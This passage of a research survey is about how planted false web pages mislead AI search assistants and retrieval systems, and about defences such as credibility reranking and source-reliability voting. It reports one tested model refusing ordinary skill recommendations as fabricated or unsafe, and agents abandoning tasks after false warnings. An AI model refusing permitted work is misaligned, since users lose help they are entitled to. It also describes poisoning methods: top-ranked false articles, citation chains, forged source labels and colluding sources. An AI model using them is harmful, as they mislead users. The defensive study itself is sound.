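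The two explanations are compatible, since seeding can explain why the false page exists and the void can explain why the chatbot uses it. Lawfare also describes disinformation that exploits voids, and NewsGuard's own co-chief executive blames missing coverage in a commentary (Crovitz, in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*). Knowing about the void is more useful for defending a search assistant, because a void can be noticed when a user asks the question. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines attach a warning to searches that hit a void and pass it on to the chatbot. They also suggest working with news organisations to fill voids in advance, which resembles adding correct documents to a corpus, except that the assistant's developer doesn't control the web.

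### A false page at the top, with true pages below it

Adding correct pages where they are missing helps only if the assistant uses them. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested this on invented worlds with 15,476 articles across 77 websites. The people, laws and companies in them don't exist, so the models could not answer from memory. Each model could search and open articles over up to 100 rounds. In half the runs, they placed one false article at the top of the first set of search results and left everything else in the index. Each percentage below comes from 5,870 answers to 587 questions.

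| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The models hardly searched more when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls per question with the article and 6.45 without it. The models also stayed highly confident in their wrong answers. Both happened even though the prompt included a warning that some sources were unreliable and advice to compare several.

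One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law on AI agents. At least four independent articles gave it as $2.5 million. The false article cited a made-up study, put the fine at $8.7 million and claimed that the lower figure came from an earlier draft of the law. Dismissing the truth as outdated also made CorruptRAG hard to dilute. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, opened the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure. More searching would not have corrected those answers, because the model had already found the correct figure.

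People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions were answerable. This human comparison is rough because it used 50 questions from one world, the participants seem to have answered each question under both conditions, and 93% of 50 isn't a whole number. All six models tested came from OpenAI, none is newer than GPT-5, and the two smallest answered almost nothing correctly even without the false article.

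Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat the first search result as the most reliable, but they did not test the false article at a lower rank. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) varied the rank in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They placed three attacker pages at the top, middle or bottom of about ten search results, and the position made no significant difference.

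The attack's success depended on how many sources appeared to agree. When seemingly independent pages recommended the attacker's product, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single page had almost no effect, in contrast to Schuster's finding that repetition can make models favour less credible sources. The rank result comes from one model and from product recommendations, so it doesn't rule out an effect of rank in the synthetic worlds. But it suggests that moving a false page down the list may achieve little if the model still reads it.

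### How newer assistants behave

Chen and colleagues ran their main test on 13 models, most of them from 2026. They asked 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one or three of the top Google results with pages that promoted a particular brand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's brand and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4%. Averaged across models, a single page posing as an authority succeeded 14.2% of the time. Three pages that formed a chain of citations, with a review citing the authority and a forum post citing both, succeeded 37.2% of the time.

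The number of searches a model ran did not predict how well it resisted the attack. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.36 times per case and seems to have relied on what it learned in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched 4.90 times per case, more than either of the two most resistant models, and recommended the attacker's brand in 9.1% of cases.

Resistance can also come from a general suspicion that makes an assistant less useful. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked two of the models to recommend add-ons, called skills, for the AI assistant OpenClaw. With no attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well, but with three planted pages promoting a nonexistent skill, it gave the command to install that skill every time.

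Bi and colleagues published a harder test in September 2026. Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions by searching a collection of 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted ones about invented brands. Each planted page made a bare claim, worked the claim into an ordinary guide or ranking, or backed it with fake certificates, reports and user feedback. The table gives the share of answers that recommended an invented brand, counting only runs in which the agent had come across one. The second figure in each cell is for a prompt that urged caution.

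| Agent | Bare claim | Claim inside a guide or ranking | Claim with fake support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% → 17.2% | 38.6% → 19.6% | 51.6% → 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% → 33.3% | 47.6% → 49.2% | 46.8% → 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% → 10.9% | 32.3% → 24.2% | 35.9% → 18.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% → 54.7% | 63.8% → 51.7% | 65.1% → 46.8% |

These rates are much higher than the best results from Chen and colleagues, and the Claude figures especially seem to conflict. The two tests used different Claude models, and Bi and colleagues counted even weak recommendations, such as calling a product worth considering. They also left out runs in which the agent never encountered the invented brand. Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score does not show that Claude models generally resist planted pages.

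The agents rarely checked the invented brands. In about 2% of runs, an agent searched for independent information about the brand and then opened a new page that the attacker had not written. The cautious prompt raised this to about 17%. These figures probably undercount attempts to check, because they exclude agents that looked for independent reviews, found none and stopped, even though finding none is a good reason for doubt. With the cautious prompt, agents checked equally often for all three forms of planted page, but they recommended the invented brand in 28.6% of runs for bare claims and 38.6% for claims with fake support. The extra failures therefore came from how the agents judged the evidence.

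Being able to search again helped somewhat. Bi and colleagues compared two of the agents, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, with versions that had to answer from the results of a single search. The agents that could keep searching recommended fewer invented brands, though they were not consistently better at recognising why the evidence was unreliable. Letting the same two models reason before answering lowered the rate of recommending invented brands by a further 9 to 20 percentage points. With the cautious prompt, the ten agents used about a quarter more tokens on average, and their answers became slightly less useful.

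*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) audited the newest models in any of these tests. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from ten fixed search results in shuffled order, one of which promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. The three OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, never cited that article. Claude Fable 5.1 cited it in 6% of answers, Claude Opus 5.5 in 24% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 26%. All six models cited it much less often than they would have by choosing results at random. The Claude models cited about seven of the ten results per answer and the OpenAI models about three, so random choice would have included it in roughly 70% of the Claude models' answers and 30% of the OpenAI models'.

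A short note in the assistant's memory weakened that avoidance in one model, Opus 5.5. When Hagar added that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, the model cited the false article in 54% of answers. The audit recorded only citations, so some of these answers may have mentioned the article to reject it.

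## Reranking by the credibility of the source

A false page can mislead a model from anywhere in the retrieval pool, so a ranking defence has to push it out of the top-k. Rerankers that score only relevance may instead promote false pages, as MonoT5 did with the health pages. Credibility reranking raises or lowers a document's rank using a second score for how far the system should trust it. Applying this score takes one line of arithmetic, but obtaining an accurate one is much harder.

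### Vera, which needs the answer

Researchers at the University of Waterloo built an early system of this kind, Vera, for health searches during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Vera* (2021) reports the same weakness in relevance rankers even when their training text is mostly credible. In *H2oloo at TREC 2020*, Pradeep, Ma and colleagues therefore add a second model, LabelT5, to the relevance reranker. LabelT5 takes the question and the most relevant segment of a page and estimates the probability of three labels: "true" if the page presents the treatment as effective, "false" if it presents it as ineffective, and "weak" if it is inconclusive. The system then moves the pages most likely to be "true" to the top if the correct answer is yes, or those most likely to be "false" if it is no.

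Vera therefore ranks a page by its claims, regardless of the publisher, and must be given the correct answer first. The table shows its scores at TREC 2020. A good ranking has a high score for helpful pages and a low score for harmful ones.

| Ranking | Helpful pages | Harmful pages |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.368 | 0.120 |
| MonoT5 | 0.440 | 0.113 |
| MonoT5, with the answer written into the query | 0.511 | 0.075 |
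| LabelT5, applied to that ranking | 0.449 | 0.015 |
| Average of the last two scores | 0.490 | 0.016 |

LabelT5 cut the harmful score by four-fifths but also lowered the helpful score. Averaging the two models' scores recovered most of that loss. Pradeep and colleagues also tried a crude way to favor credible sources. They put the names of health authorities at the start of the query, which lowered the harmful score only from 0.075 to 0.065.

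The need for a correct answer is a serious limitation, and it also applied to the helpful documents that experimenters wrote to dilute attacks. Vera was again given the answers at the 2021 track, and TREC's *Health Misinformation Track results* list its scores as 0.254 for helpful pages and 0.031 for harmful ones. In the same results, one of the team's relevance-only rankings scored about five times as high for harmful pages. In 2022 the team also entered Vera in a task that required it to predict the answers. According to TREC, it got 68% of the 50 questions right, and its error rates imply that it answered yes to 12 of the 25 questions whose answer was no. TREC's figures for the team's automatic ranking that year include a score of 0.116 for harmful pages, nearly four times Vera's 2021 score, although the questions had changed.

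### A fixed weight for each type of source

A simpler method needs no answer and does not examine a document's claims. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a number for its type of source:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

where s is the source type of document d and λ(s) is its reliability prior, meaning the trust it gets before anyone looks at the content. They set the priors by hand at 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

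The system first retrieves 3k candidates by similarity, reranks them by the new score and keeps the top k. With k = 5 it chooses from 15 documents. If it reranked only the five most similar ones, it could change their order but could not remove any of them. An invented example shows the effect of the priors, and of a false label:

| Page | Similarity | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial page, labelled AI-generated | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.246 |
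| Genuine page, labelled peer-reviewed | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.570 |
| The same adversarial page, relabelled peer-reviewed | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.779 |

The adversarial page would rank first on similarity alone. It scores far below the top page when its label is accurate, but it ranks first again when the label is forged.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the method on 120 health documents. Ten were adversarial, all labeled AI-generated or user-generated, so the priors counted against them by design. Over ten questions, precision at five (the share of the top five documents that are relevant) rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but the adversarial share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28. Across the 50 top-five places for the ten questions, relevant documents gained 12 places and adversarial documents lost two. The adversarial share fell on four questions, stayed the same on four and rose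 on two.

Precision could improve so much more because it measured whether a document matched the question's topic, regardless of its source. A source prior contains no information about topic, so it can raise this kind of precision only if on-topic documents tend to come from highly rated sources, as they evidently did in this corpus.

The figures for precision and adversarial share may come from different runs. On the last four questions, precision was 0.80 and the adversarial share was 0.25. These add up to more than 100% of the top five documents, so either some adversarial documents counted as relevant, or the precision test left them out of the index. Another experiment makes the second explanation more likely. It adjusted the priors after every question and should have lowered them for any source type that supplied an adversarial document, but the priors for AI-generated and user-generated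 text never changed, which suggests that its index contained no adversarial documents. If the precision test also left them out, the large gain in precision was measured without an attack.

The small effect on adversarial documents is more surprising, given how heavily the priors penalise them. A user-generated post with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.32, and a peer-reviewed article needs a similarity of only 0.34 to beat it. Adversarial documents still held 14 of the 50 places, which suggests that the 15 candidates often included fewer than five well-rated documents anywhere close to the question for the reranker to promote.

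Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that two questions got worse because reranking pushed down harmless documents from low-rated sources, making room for adversarial ones. Under the formula, one document can overtake another only if it has a higher prior, so these adversarial documents must have been user-generated posts that overtook harmless documents labelled as AI-generated or unknown.

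The method also depends on large differences between the priors. On four of the questions, precision was 0.50 without the priors and 0.80 with them, but only 0.55 when the gap between the highest and lowest prior shrank from 0.65 to 0.25. With so few questions, all these results are exploratory, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge.

They also report that adversarial documents with falsely elevated labels were harder to suppress than correctly labelled ones, but they plot the results without stating the rates. This follows from the formula, because when every document has the same prior, the prior cancels out and the ranking again depends on similarity, which the attacker can raise.

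An optional step could help an attacker who has no forged label. It raises a document's prior according to the priors of its three nearest neighbours in the index. If an AI-generated page imitated three peer-reviewed articles, with a similarity of 0.80 to each, its prior would rise from 0.30 to about 0.53. In the experiment, the step made little difference.

### ReliableRAG: scoring claims and linking them

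A source label applies to the whole document, including any false sentence in it. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores individual claims instead. The method is for questions that combine facts from several documents, where one false fact can make all the later reasoning wrong. One example asks which cartoon character, created in 1934, the University of Oregon gained permission to use through Leo Harris's handshake deal with Walt Disney. The answer is Donald Duck, but a planted document names Mickey Mouse.

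The first two steps take place in advance:

1. A language model breaks each document into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Donald Duck, creation year, 1934).
2. A second model gives each triple a credibility score from 0 to 10, using its own knowledge. It checks whether the subject and object exist and then whether the stated relation between them holds. A triple that makes Einstein the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics gets 0, because both the man and the prize are real but the relation is false.

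When a question arrives, the system computes a reliability score for every triple:

reliability = α × similarity + (1 − α) × credibility

Jiang and colleagues found the best balance at α = 0.4. The most reliable triples become the options in a multiple-choice prompt. A third model picks the one that best helps answer the question, or stops if the chain of triples is already sufficient. The system adds the chosen triple to its search query and repeats the process. In the Oregon example, the first triple connects Harris's deal to Donald Duck and the second gives the year 1934. The system follows several chains at once and ranks them by the product of the probabilities the model gave each choice.

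The answering model then receives the best five chains, either as triples alone or as the full documents that supplied them, depending on the version. On HotpotQA, the triples came to about 156 tokens, compared with 580 for ordinary retrieved documents.

### CrAM: reducing attention instead of rank

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, keep every document in the prompt but reduce the influence of the less credible ones. A language model contains many attention heads (1,024 in Llama3-8B), each of which distributes weights over the words in the prompt. The weights determine how much each word contributes to the head's output, and they sum to one. CrAM first rescales the documents' credibility scores so that they run from 0 to 1:

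s̄ = (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

It then multiplies the attention on each word of a document by that document's s̄ and rescales the results to sum to one again. The words of the question keep their full weight.

CrAM does this only in selected attention heads. To find them, Deng and colleagues took questions with one known false document, suppressed attention to that document in one head at a time, and measured how far the probability of the false answer fell. They averaged the results over 100 questions and chose the heads with the largest effects. On Natural Questions, Llama3-8B gave exactly the right answer to 36.9% of questions when CrAM changed only the selected heads, compared with 22.4% when it changed all of them.

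The rescaling always gives the lowest-scored document an s̄ of zero, even when none of the documents is adversarial and the scores are 8, 9 and 10. The selected heads then give no weight to that document, which may contain the answer. CrAM also needs access to the model's internal workings, so developers can use it with open-weight models they run themselves, but not with models they can reach only through a company's API.

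### The cost of estimating credibility

Both methods look much better when the experimenters supply the scores. In this setting, which the two papers call ideal, every Wikipedia document gets 10 and every planted document gets 1. A real system has to estimate the scores, usually by asking a language model. The table gives Jiang and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B with one planted document per question. The figures are exact-match rates, the share of answers identical to the reference answer.

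| Method | HotpotQA, ideal scores | HotpotQA, estimated scores | MuSiQue, ideal scores | MuSiQue, estimated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores stated in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% | 20.1% | 15.3% |
| Low-scoring documents removed | – | 38.6% | – | 15.3% |
| CrAM | 50.8% | 33.4% | 19.8% | 8.3% |
| ReliableRAG, triples | 53.4% | 40.3% | 29.1% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG, full documents | 55.1% | 32.3% | 30.9% | 17.6% |

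With a planted document and no defence, the model scored 19.3% on HotpotQA and 3.3% on MuSiQue, compared with 49.9% and 18.9% without the planted document. Estimated credibility scores were thus much better than no defence, but on HotpotQA the triples version of ReliableRAG lost 13 points with them and the full-documents version lost 23. The full-documents version probably lost more because a single well-scored triple from the planted document can bring the whole document back into the prompt.

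With estimated scores, the triples version beat simply removing low-scoring documents by less than two points on HotpotQA and by about four on MuSiQue. Most of its advantage on HotpotQA therefore depended on scores that no deployed system would have.

The quality of the estimates explains much of this. Jiang and colleagues measured it with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Their scoring model, GLM-4-Flash, reached 0.86 for whole documents and only 0.67 for triples. The triples figure is somewhat too low, because it counts every triple from a planted document as false and some of them are true. In a simplified version of ReliableRAG, replacing GLM-4-Flash with the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B raised the HotpotQA result from 34.4% to 41.3%. That gain is about half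 of what the triples version lost to estimation, although Jiang and colleagues call such differences relatively small.

Deng and colleagues found a smaller loss. With four genuine passages and one false one, Llama3-8B scored 16.0% on Natural Questions without a defence, 36.9% under CrAM with ideal scores and 30.7% with scores from GPT-3.5, whose AUC was 0.80. The ideal result is higher than the 33.1% the model scored with no false passage, because many of the false passages mentioned the correct answer while denying it. When they blanked out those mentions, the ideal result fell to 33.8%.

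The two papers' results conflict on whether CrAM works better than removing low-scoring documents. Deng and colleagues found that CrAM with estimated scores beat removal for all three models on both datasets. Jiang and colleagues found it worse than removal in seven of nine comparisons. One likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues' questions need facts from several documents, so a wrongly low score for any one of them can lead to a wrong answer. Each group was also testing its own method against the alternatives, which may have affected the results.

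In both papers, the model scores documents using what it learned in training. This works for subjects like Nobel Prizes and cartoon characters, but not for recent or private information. An attacker could also avoid claims that a model would classify as false, as Wan and colleagues did when they rewrote fabricated evidence. A score based on the source has other weaknesses, but it avoids both of these problems because it doesn't depend on the model's training data about the subject.

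### Good sources that err and new ones without a record

A prior describes a type of source on average, but an individual government page can be wrong or out of date. Under Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's priors, a blog can't score more than 0.50, because similarity can't exceed 1. Any government page with a similarity above 0.56 outranks it, even if the page is mistaken and the blog answers the question perfectly. The outdated medical guidance that Ahmed and colleagues collected was once official, so a source prior would have favoured it. Priors closer together would make it easier for the blog to outrank the government page, but in the health test they also removed most of the benefit.

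A source's score can also change with its record. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) raises a source's score when the source contributes to answers that users judge correct and lowers it when the source contributes to errors. It keeps a separate score for usefulness, because models sometimes answer without using the retrieved documents. This approach depends on users noticing errors, and an attacker could supply false feedback. A source can also build up trust with accurate documents and then publish a false one. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in ClaimTrust, an earlier scoring system, where false claims gained high authority by appearing among many true ones.

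A new source has no track record to judge. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give unknown sources a prior of 0.35, which would rank a correct page from a new publisher very low. That prior is also higher than the 0.30 for AI-generated text, so an attacker could benefit slightly from not labeling text as AI-generated.

Jia and colleagues work on cybersecurity reports, where the newest document is often the most important. Their AuthRank system builds a network in which a later document "cites" an earlier one if a language model classifies the later one as continuing the same discussion. It then applies PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages, so a document gains authority when other authoritative documents cite it. The system retrieves the 2k most similar passages and keeps the k with the most authority.

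Documents cite only earlier ones, so the newest document in the corpus has no citations. To compensate, AuthRank reduces the authority of old documents by one percentage point for each month beyond a set age, and gives every document a bonus equal to the average authority of its authors' earlier work. This bonus helps new reports by known analysts but not those by newcomers.

On poisoned versions of MS MARCO, AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10–15%. Jia and colleagues also asked the system five questions about hacker groups, and it answered four correctly. For the fifth, the search returned only poisoned documents and the system gave no answer, which is the best a ranking method can do in such a data void. The attacker in these tests doesn't know about AuthRank. An attacker who did could give a false document authority by planting later documents that continue its discussion.

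### Borrowed reputations and forged labels

Many reputable sites publish material from strangers, including comments, uploaded files and wiki edits, and a credibility score for the whole site also covers that material. *CiteShade* (2026) considers an attacker in this position, who maintains one page, uploads one document or supplies one entry in a data feed. The attack makes the model state the planted claim but cite a different, trusted source. A reader who checked only the source's reputation would be reassured, although the cited document doesn't support the claim.

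The obvious remedy is to score pages or authors instead of sites. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's priors allow this, since a forum post on a hospital's website could count as user-generated. But a person or program has to classify every page correctly, and a misclassification has the same effect as a forged label.

Forging a source takes little skill when a system trusts what a document says about its own origin. In Schuster's experiment, even invented newspapers and agencies swayed the models, and all of the models preferred a claim with a named source to one without. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) cites a real case, the "Doppelganger" operation, which created more than 700 fake news sites that imitated the designs of legitimate media. Such sites could get a high authority score from one recent system, which rewards good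 layout and few advertisements.

Developers can make forgery harder by storing labels where a document's author can't edit them, for example by recording the address from which their own software fetched each page. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) supports this approach, though its experiment tested AI agents and did not involve reranking. It measured how often false warnings made agents abandon a task. GPT-5.4 abandoned 27% of tasks when the warnings carried truthful source tags and 20% when they carried forged ones. Logs showed that the agents checked an official record kept outside the text. When the attacker changed that record, stopping became the appropriate response, and GPT-5.4 abandoned 93% of tasks. Two other models followed the same pattern.

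Cryptographic signatures offer another way to verify a source. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), an attacker can't technically forge the signer's identity but can easily remove the signature, and valid provenance doesn't prove that the content is true. A reranker could make removal pointless by placing unsigned documents last, but this would also demote honest publishers that don't sign their pages.

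## Estimating reliability by checking sources against each other

A valid signature identifies a publisher but doesn't show how often that publisher is right, and a hand-set prior is only someone's guess at the publisher's accuracy. When several sources cover the same subjects, a system can estimate each source's accuracy without knowing any answers in advance by measuring how often it agrees with the others. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes RA-RAG, a system built on this idea. The revised version (Hwang and colleagues) was published at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025. In RA-RAG, a source is a separate collection of documents, such as one newspaper's archive.

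The estimation step comes from crowdsourcing, where a company pays strangers to label images and must then work out which of them were careless. RA-RAG adapts the version in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014).

### The algorithm

RA-RAG starts by generating M fact-checking questions and obtaining an answer to each from each of N sources. Call source i's answer to question j y_ij, and its voting weight v_i. Every weight starts at 1. The system then repeats three steps:

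1. It takes a weighted majority vote on every question. The winner ŷ_j is the answer a with the largest total Σ_i v_i · 1[y_ij = a], where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.
2. It estimates each source's reliability, ŵ_i, as the share of the questions answered by source i on which y_ij = ŷ_j.
3. It sets the new weights to v_i = N·ŵ_i − 1.

The loop ends when the results stop changing. No step uses known correct answers, so ŵ_i measures agreement with the weighted majority, which equals accuracy only if the majority is right.

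The constant in step 3 differs from Li and Yu's. Their weight is L·ŵ_i − 1, where L is the number of possible labels. Somebody who guesses at random among L labels is right 1/L of the time, so gets a weight of zero. RA-RAG's questions are open-ended and have no fixed L, so Hwang and colleagues instead use the number of sources as a stand-in for the largest number of distinct answers the sources could give.

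This substitution can matter a good deal. Suppose one source is right 90% of the time and two others are right 50% of the time. With N = 3, the good source outvotes the other two by 1.7 to 1.0. With N = 10 they tie at 8, and with N = 20 the good source loses by 17 to 18. Letting the two weaker sources win is reasonable if a question has many plausible wrong answers, because two independent sources would seldom give the same wrong answer by chance. But on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a drug works, a source that is right half the time is no better than chance. Li and Yu's formula with L = 2 would give it no weight, however many sources there were.

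### How the weights enter an answer

For each question, RA-RAG uses only the κ most reliable sources that hold relevant documents, where the developer chooses κ. This limits the computation needed as sources are added. The language model generates a separate answer from each selected source.

Models sometimes ignore the retrieved text and answer from their training data, so a source could be credited with a claim it doesn't contain. To prevent this, RA-RAG scores each answer with AlignScore, a model that estimates how well one text supports another, and discards answers that score below 0.1. It also discards replies saying that the source has no answer. The filter can't catch a false document, because the document fully supports the false answer.

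RA-RAG then groups answers that mean the same thing, adds up the weights behind each group, and returns the answer from the group with the largest total. Unlike some schemes that vote document by document, it has no proof of how many false documents the vote can withstand.

### One good source against two poor ones

A hypothetical example has three sources and ten fact-checking questions. Source A is right on all ten, B is right on questions 1 to 5, and C is right on questions 6 to 9. On question 10, B and C give the same false answer.

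| Round | Vote on question 10 | Reliability ŵ of A, B, C | New weight v of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False answer wins, 2 to 1 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | 1.7, 0.8, 0.5 |
| 2 | True answer wins, 1.7 to 1.3 | 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 | 2.0, 0.5, 0.2 |
| 3 | True answer wins, 2.0 to 0.7 | unchanged | unchanged |

A agrees with one other source on each of the first nine questions, so it has the highest weight after the first round, which is enough to reverse the answer to question 10 in the second round. If B and C both give the same false answer to a later question, A outvotes them by 2.0 to 0.7, whereas an unweighted vote would have chosen the false answer.

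The method worked here because B and C mostly went wrong on different questions.

### Colluding sources

In an example with five sources and ten questions, sources A and B are honest, independent and always right. One attacker runs C, D and E, which all give the same answers, true on six questions and false on four. In the first round, C, D and E outvote A and B 3 to 2 on the four questions where they disagree.

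| Sources | True accuracy | Estimated reliability ŵ | Weight v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 0.6 | 2 |
| C, D and E | 60% | 1.0 | 4 |

The 3-to-2 majority has become 12-to-4, and further rounds change nothing. If κ is 3, the system will consult only C, D and E, and ignore the honest sources, whenever all three have a relevant document. An attacker may need to control only a majority of the sources that answer the fact-checking questions, because sources without an answer are left out.

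Hwang and colleagues report that RA-RAG beat its baselines where sources differed in reliability, but their experiments don't cover a single attacker who controls several sources. They tested nine sources, including between one and seven adversaries, and each source that lied picked independently from nine wrong answers. This is a very weak attack. Suppose four of the nine sources always tell the truth and five always lie. For a false answer to at least tie in an unweighted vote, four or more of the five liars must choose the same one, which happens on about 0.6% of questions. If the five agreed on their lies beforehand, they would win every question by 5 to 4. Even with seven liars and two honest sources, independent lying leaves the honest pair ahead or tied about 70% of the time. RA-RAG's results with many adversaries are therefore evidence about careless or uncoordinated sources, but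 little evidence about coordinated ones.

Li and Yu's performance guarantee doesn't fill the gap, because it covers only a single round of reweighting on two-answer questions and assumes that workers err independently. It also requires a fairly accurate crowd, with an average accuracy of about 80% for nine workers. Li and Yu add that the full iterative method can get stuck in a local optimum, as happens in the example with C, D and E.

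### Measurements with correlated sources

Berti-Equille (2026) measured this failure in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, using language models as the sources. Thirteen agents answered 160 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Six were variants of Llama 3.2 with accuracies between 43% and 49%, and four were variants of Qwen2.5 with accuracies between 76% and 83%. Variants of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so they behave rather like colluders, although nobody coordinated them.

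| Method | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4% |
| Iterated reliability estimates, no correction | 51.3% |
| Dawid–Skene, the classic crowdsourcing method | 50.0% |
| Iterated estimates, each model family counted as about one vote | 71.6% |

Estimating reliability from agreement with Dawid–Skene did worse than not estimating it at all. The method gave the same answer as the plurality of the Llama agents on 98.8% of the questions, and that plurality was right only 47% of the time. Dawid–Skene also ranked the weak Llama agents as the most reliable. On synthetic data with 13 independent agents, it beat majority voting, 99.2% to 97.8%, so correlated errors caused the poor result.

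The correction in the last row divides each agent's vote by the size of its group. In the invented example, C, D and E would together count as one vote and lose to A and B. The groups are difficult to find. Berti-Equille identified them either by the known base model or by how often two agents gave the same answer, right or wrong. To test both methods, she added a group of artificial agents that always gave the same wrong answer. On ARC, a set of school science questions, accuracy stayed at about 86% when the system was told that these agents belonged together and was about 72% when it had to infer this from their answers.

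An older approach, which groups sources by shared errors, did much worse in that test, leaving accuracy at about 46%. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) and *Data Fusion* (2015) use shared mistakes to look for copying between databases. Two accurate, independent sources will share many true values but few false ones. However, the system can only judge which values are false from its current estimate of the truth. Once a colluding group controls that estimate, the group's false values count as correct and its members appear to share no mistakes.

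Discounting agreement can lower accuracy, because sources also agree when they are right. When Berti-Equille added ten slightly altered copies of the best agent, the accuracy of majority voting on MMLU rose from 61% to 81%, while the corrected method stayed at 71–72%. Across 2,852 mixtures of agents, the correction generally helped on MMLU and ARC when the largest group was weaker than the others and hurt when it was the strongest. She tried two statistics for distinguishing these cases without known answers, and neither worked.

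Using 20 labelled questions to pick the best single agent gave 80.5% accuracy on MMLU, compared with 71.1% for the corrected vote. A retrieval system can't rely on one source in the same way, since no source covers everything. But a developer who can verify the answers to 20 of the fact-checking questions could measure the sources' accuracy on them directly, and would notice if a group of sources that always agree was often wrong. An attacker could try to evade this check by telling the truth on any question likely to be in the test.

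### Copies that look like confirmation

Sources can depend on each other even when there is no attacker. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 news articles for near-identical text and linked 18.9% of them to an article at another outlet. Many were agency stories or articles shared between papers with the same owner. A voting system could therefore count one false agency report as a dozen separate votes.

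Their remedy is to group copies into chains and show only one report from each chain to the model that judges the claim. They tested this by inserting claims into 15,084 real articles. Without the grouping, Phi-4 accepted between 57% and 67% of false claims. With it, Phi-4 accepted 9% when the copies were plain, 14% when a language model had reworded them, and 34% when the rewriter had also invented new details. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points.

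Comparing wording found none of the reworded copies, so Metales and colleagues also compared names, dates and figures. A rewrite usually keeps these, whereas a reporter who covers the same event independently adds new ones. Comparing these details caught 91% of Phi-4's plain rewrites but only 17% of articles that journalists had based on a common source, such as a press release, because journalists add their own names and figures. Neither comparison helps against sources that agree on a lie and write it up separately, which Metales and colleagues call an open problem. *Quality of Information in Mobile Crowdsensing* (2017) had already listed colluding participants among the field's unsolved problems, along with the assumption that a source's reliability never changes.

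### Reliability that varies by subject and over time

RA-RAG gives each source one reliability score for all subjects. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) contrasts this with methods that depend on the question. A medical publisher may be excellent on drug doses and poor on tax law, and Hwang and colleagues list specialised topics among their method's limitations. Separate scores for each subject would need many more questions. With 200 fact-checking questions, the estimate for a source that is right 80% of the time has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Splitting those questions across 20 subjects leaves ten per subject and raises the margin to about 25 points.

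*W-RAG* (2026) does recalculate source weights for every request, but from different information. Seventy per cent of a source's score depends on how well its topics match the request, and the rest on whether it has suitable documents. A collection of false pages about one drug would score very well on questions about that drug.

Scores can also track a source over time, as the feedback-based scores do in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*. Each score is a running total, and the size of each change depends on how much the source's document contributed to the answer. The experiment used Natural Questions and six sources, with between 0% and 100% of their content corrupted. The table shows accuracy after 500 warm-up questions, using the version of the scoring that doesn't need reference answers.

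| Model | What was corrupted | No source scores | Learned source scores | Nothing corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Words within documents | 30.6% | 42.7% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Whole documents | 28.7% | 30.6% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Words within documents | 37.4% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
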